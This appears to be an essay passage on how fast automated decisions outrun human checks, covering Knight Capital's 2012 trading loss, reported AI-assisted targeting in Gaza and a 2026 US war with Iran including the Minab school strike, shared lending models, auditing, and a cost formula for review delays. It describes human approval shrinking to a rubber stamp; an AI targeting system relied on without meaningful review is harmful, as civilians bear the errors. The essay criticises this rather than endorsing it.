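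The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

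When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders even after it had bought or sold enough shares. From 212 customer orders, the router produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million a minute. Other investors were affected too, because in 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight was doing most of the trading.

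Knight's staff could have found the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The router kept sending orders while technicians looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

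As Wiener would have expected, people who had the power to stop the machine lacked the information to use it well. But speed was only part of the cause. The e-mails gave staff nearly an hour and a half to respond, and the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

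The router was not intelligent by any standard, but its speed turned a small oversight into a disaster. A clerk who mistakenly repeated a trade once a minute would have made 45 bad trades by the time someone stopped him. More people watching the screen would not have helped much, because only another machine could react within the first second. Knight needed a limit that cut off orders automatically. Such a limit doesn't have to identify the fault, so it can work before anyone understands what has gone wrong. Knight already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC's 2013 announcement called the first enforcement action under its market access rule.

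### The time people spend checking AI-generated targets

A bad trade costs money, and the firm can sometimes sell the shares again. Nobody can reverse an air strike, so the time people spend checking a target matters much more. Most of what the public knows about these checks comes from unnamed officials, and armies dispute important parts of it.

The best-known account concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the testimony, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics of a militant they matched. Its list of potential targets reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the army reportedly knew that it was only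 90% accurate. Fortune said it could not verify the claims.

Officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). Another officer, quoted in *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, Magzter's reprint of the Guardian's report, described handling dozens of targets a day and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

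At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If "90% accurate" means that one listed person in ten was not a militant, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone.

The Israeli army (IDF) rejected this account in its reply to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. According to the reply, the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

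The two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender is. They may not contradict each other on the time spent checking, because the IDF described what its directives require and gave no figure for how long analysts take. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them, though it says the evidence suggests more concern with speed than accuracy. Israel's critics don't generally claim that the machines fire by themselves. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* states that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons, so the dispute is about what a human approval consisted of.

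The United States has since used AI on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its main platform is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they have a fifth as much time to review each target. Manson also describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the machine had flagged each target.

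On the first day of the war, two American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That article retells a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former US officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as military.

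Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another account of Bloomberg's findings, reports that staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and that Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The teams that work to prevent civilian harm had been reduced, and nobody from them reviewed the site.

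Reviewers need time to check a machine's proposal, but they also need independent evidence to check it against. More time alone might not have saved the school. An American analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. People reviewed the building again in later years and still did not update the database. An officer who spent an hour rereading the same entry in February 2026 would probably have approved the strike too. But satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings, so an officer with recent images and a few minutes to look at them might well have stopped it.

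Whether AI was involved in the targeting, and whether it failed, rem in dispute. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and sees no evidence that its software was at fault, and Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* reports that one US senator said there was no reason to believe AI was involved in targeting in the war at all, though she wanted confirmation. Unnamed sources told CNN that it was involved. Three other senators have asked for investigations into reported AI failures, including one at Minab, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their material does not independently establish that AI failed there.

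There is also no published figure for how long American officers spend on each target. The reports of hours becoming minutes describe the preparation of target lists, not final approval. At 1,000 strikes a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each strike, but 50 reviewers sharing the work would have 72 minutes.

The Pentagon says people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). But an officer who approves a target in a few seconds is also making a decision in the formal sense. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough for control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Naming a commander may settle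 who answers for a strike, and so narrow the responsibility gap, without improving the human check on the target.

Supporters of military AI argue that better information should spare civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, replies that there is no evidence that Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. One of the men inside, a labourer called Barakat, lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they were driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the men in it were civilians, and detecting vehicles more accurately does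 not show a commander who is inside them.

### Fewer mistakes, but on the same people

A fast system can also take over decisions that thousands of people used to make. Suppose 100,000 people, all of whom would repay, each apply to the same ten lenders for a loan. That makes a million decisions, and every refusal is a mistake. The lenders could employ 10,000 clerks, each of whom handles 100 applications and refuses 5% of them, independently of the others. Or all ten lenders could use one model that refuses only 1%.

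| | 10,000 clerks | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| People refused by at least one lender | About 40,000 | 1,000 |
| People refused by five or more lenders | About 6 | 1,000 |
| People refused by all ten | Almost certainly none | 1,000 |

The model makes a fifth as many mistakes as clerks do, and none about 99,000 of the people. But if every lender gives it the same information, it will wrongly refuse the same 1,000 people every time, so they can't get a loan anywhere. A person whom a clerk wrongly refuses can try another lender and will probably succeed.

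In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one firm usually isn't a moral problem in itself. They think it becomes one when many firms use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because a person may then lose a broad range of opportunities for no good reason.

For someone who judges by results, the choice between the model and the clerks depends on how much worse it is to be refused everywhere than to be refused once. If ten refusals are just ten times as bad as one, the model is clearly better. The clerks do better only if being refused everywhere is more than 50 times as bad as a single refusal, because 1,000 people are refused everywhere under the model, while the clerks make 50,000 mistakes. That seems unlikely for a holiday loan but quite plausible for a home, because a refusal from one landlord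 delays someone by a week, while refusals from every landlord may leave them homeless.

Sharing a model can even make decisions worse on average. Jon Kleinberg, one of the researchers behind the bail study, and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Suppose, for example, that two employers, in random order, each hire one of three candidates. One candidate is excellent and the other two are ordinary. Each employer has its own interviewer, who has a 50% chance of ranking the excellent candidate first, a 25% chance of ranking her second, and a 25% chance of ranking her third. A program has a 60% chance of ranking her first, a 20% chance of ranking her second, and a 20% chance of ranking her third.

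If both employers use the program, one of them hires her whenever it ranks her first or second, which is 80% of the time. If both rely on their own interviewers, the employer who chooses first hires her 50% of the time. When that employer misses her, the other employer's interviewer compares her with the one ordinary candidate left and prefers her 62.5% of the time. Her chance of a job is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%. The two interviewers do slightly better than the shared program, although each is less accurate than it is, because the second can correct the first one's mistake.

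Yet each employer has a reason to use the program. Switching to it raises an employer's chance of hiring her from 37.5% to 40% if the other employer uses it, and from about 41% to 47.5% if the other does not. Both will probably switch, and together they will then hire her less often than before.

Noise makes each decision less accurate, but when errors are independent, a person wrongly refused by one clerk may still be accepted by another. The comparison of formulas with experts did not show this advantage. Real clerks, however, are less independent than those in the example. If most lenders in a town distrust the same minority, its members may be refused everywhere even if no lender uses a computer, and a shared model with a 1% error rate could help them. Models can also be less alike than in the example, particularly when lenders have different information about an applicant.

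### Auditing and repairing one model

Defenders of the single model reply that its mistakes are much easier to find and fix. An auditor can test how it treats widows by giving it a thousand applications that differ only in marital status and comparing the answers. She can't do the same with 10,000 clerks, who would give different answers on different days and might behave better while she was watching. Once she finds a fault, the developer can correct it for everyone. Obermeyer and colleagues could show what was wrong with the health-care algorithm, and suggest a better label, because the algorithm applied one rule to all its patients.

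Using a model also makes it easier to help people harmed by its past mistakes. If the lenders have kept the applications, they can run the corrected model on all of them overnight and write to everyone whose result has changed. Few employers could get thousands of clerks to reconsider decisions from three years ago.

This is a strong reply, but somebody has to look for the fault. Each lender sees a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, which looks excellent compared with its clerks. Unless an auditor compares records across lenders, none of them will see that the same applicants are being refused everywhere. Disagreement among ten clerks is a sign that at least one of them is wrong, but ten copies of a model agree even when they are wrong, and their agreement looks like confirmation. An eleventh lender may even count the earlier refusals against the applicant.

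Errors can also last for years under central control. Robodebt was a single formula that officials could have changed at any time, and it ran for four years. A repair can even make things worse, as it did when Knight's technicians removed the code that worked. If a developer sends a faulty correction to every lender at once, they will all refuse a new group of people. It is safer to try the correction with one lender first and keep the old version ready.

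Lenders could also preserve some independence by using different models, or by sending a random share of refusals to a person who doesn't know what the model decided. Decisions would be somewhat less accurate on average, but the 1,000 excluded applicants would get another chance, and auditors would have the independent judgements they need to identify those applicants.

### When slowing down helps

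A delay for review is worthwhile when the harm it should prevent is greater than its cost:

p × r × H > d

Here p is the probability that the decision is wrong, r is the probability that a review would catch the mistake, H is the harm the mistake would do, and d is the cost of waiting. Suppose a program that selects tenants for eviction is wrong 1% of the time, a three-day review catches half of its mistakes, and a wrongful eviction does £20,000 of harm. The review prevents an average of £100 of harm per case, so if three days' delay costs £45, the landlord should wait. A cursory review that catches one mistake in fifty prevents only £4 of harm per case, which is less than the delay costs. A reviewer may also overturn correct decisions, which would reduce the benefit further.

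A wrong decision does less harm if someone can reverse it, so it makes sense to take more time over decisions that are hard to reverse. A hospital program can assign a bed at once, since a nurse can move the patient later, but it should wait for a doctor before it cancels an operation. For trading software, Knight's experience suggests that automatic limits are better than human approval of each order, because a person could not keep up.

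American officers describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and whoever completes it faster has an advantage, as Lyngaas explains. An army that pauses for review may lose people to an enemy that doesn't. This is a persuasive argument against waiting when a missile is already in the air, but much less persuasive when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. Analysts could have checked the school at Minab long before the war, when a day's delay would have done no harm. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that look for inconsistencies in old intelligence, and they have already found some, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Zee News. Speed can therefore help the people who check a decision as well as those who make it, provided they start early enough.

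Some information arrives at the same pace however fast the machine is. Wiener thought this was true of the consequences of scientific progress, which may take longer than a lifetime to appear. He called it naive to assume that using new powers faster is always better. The council's housing program ranked 9,000 applicants in under a minute, but the woman in 7,000th place still needs time to open the letter, find someone to advise her and tell the council about her partner. A faster program would not let the council shorten the two weeks it gives her to object.
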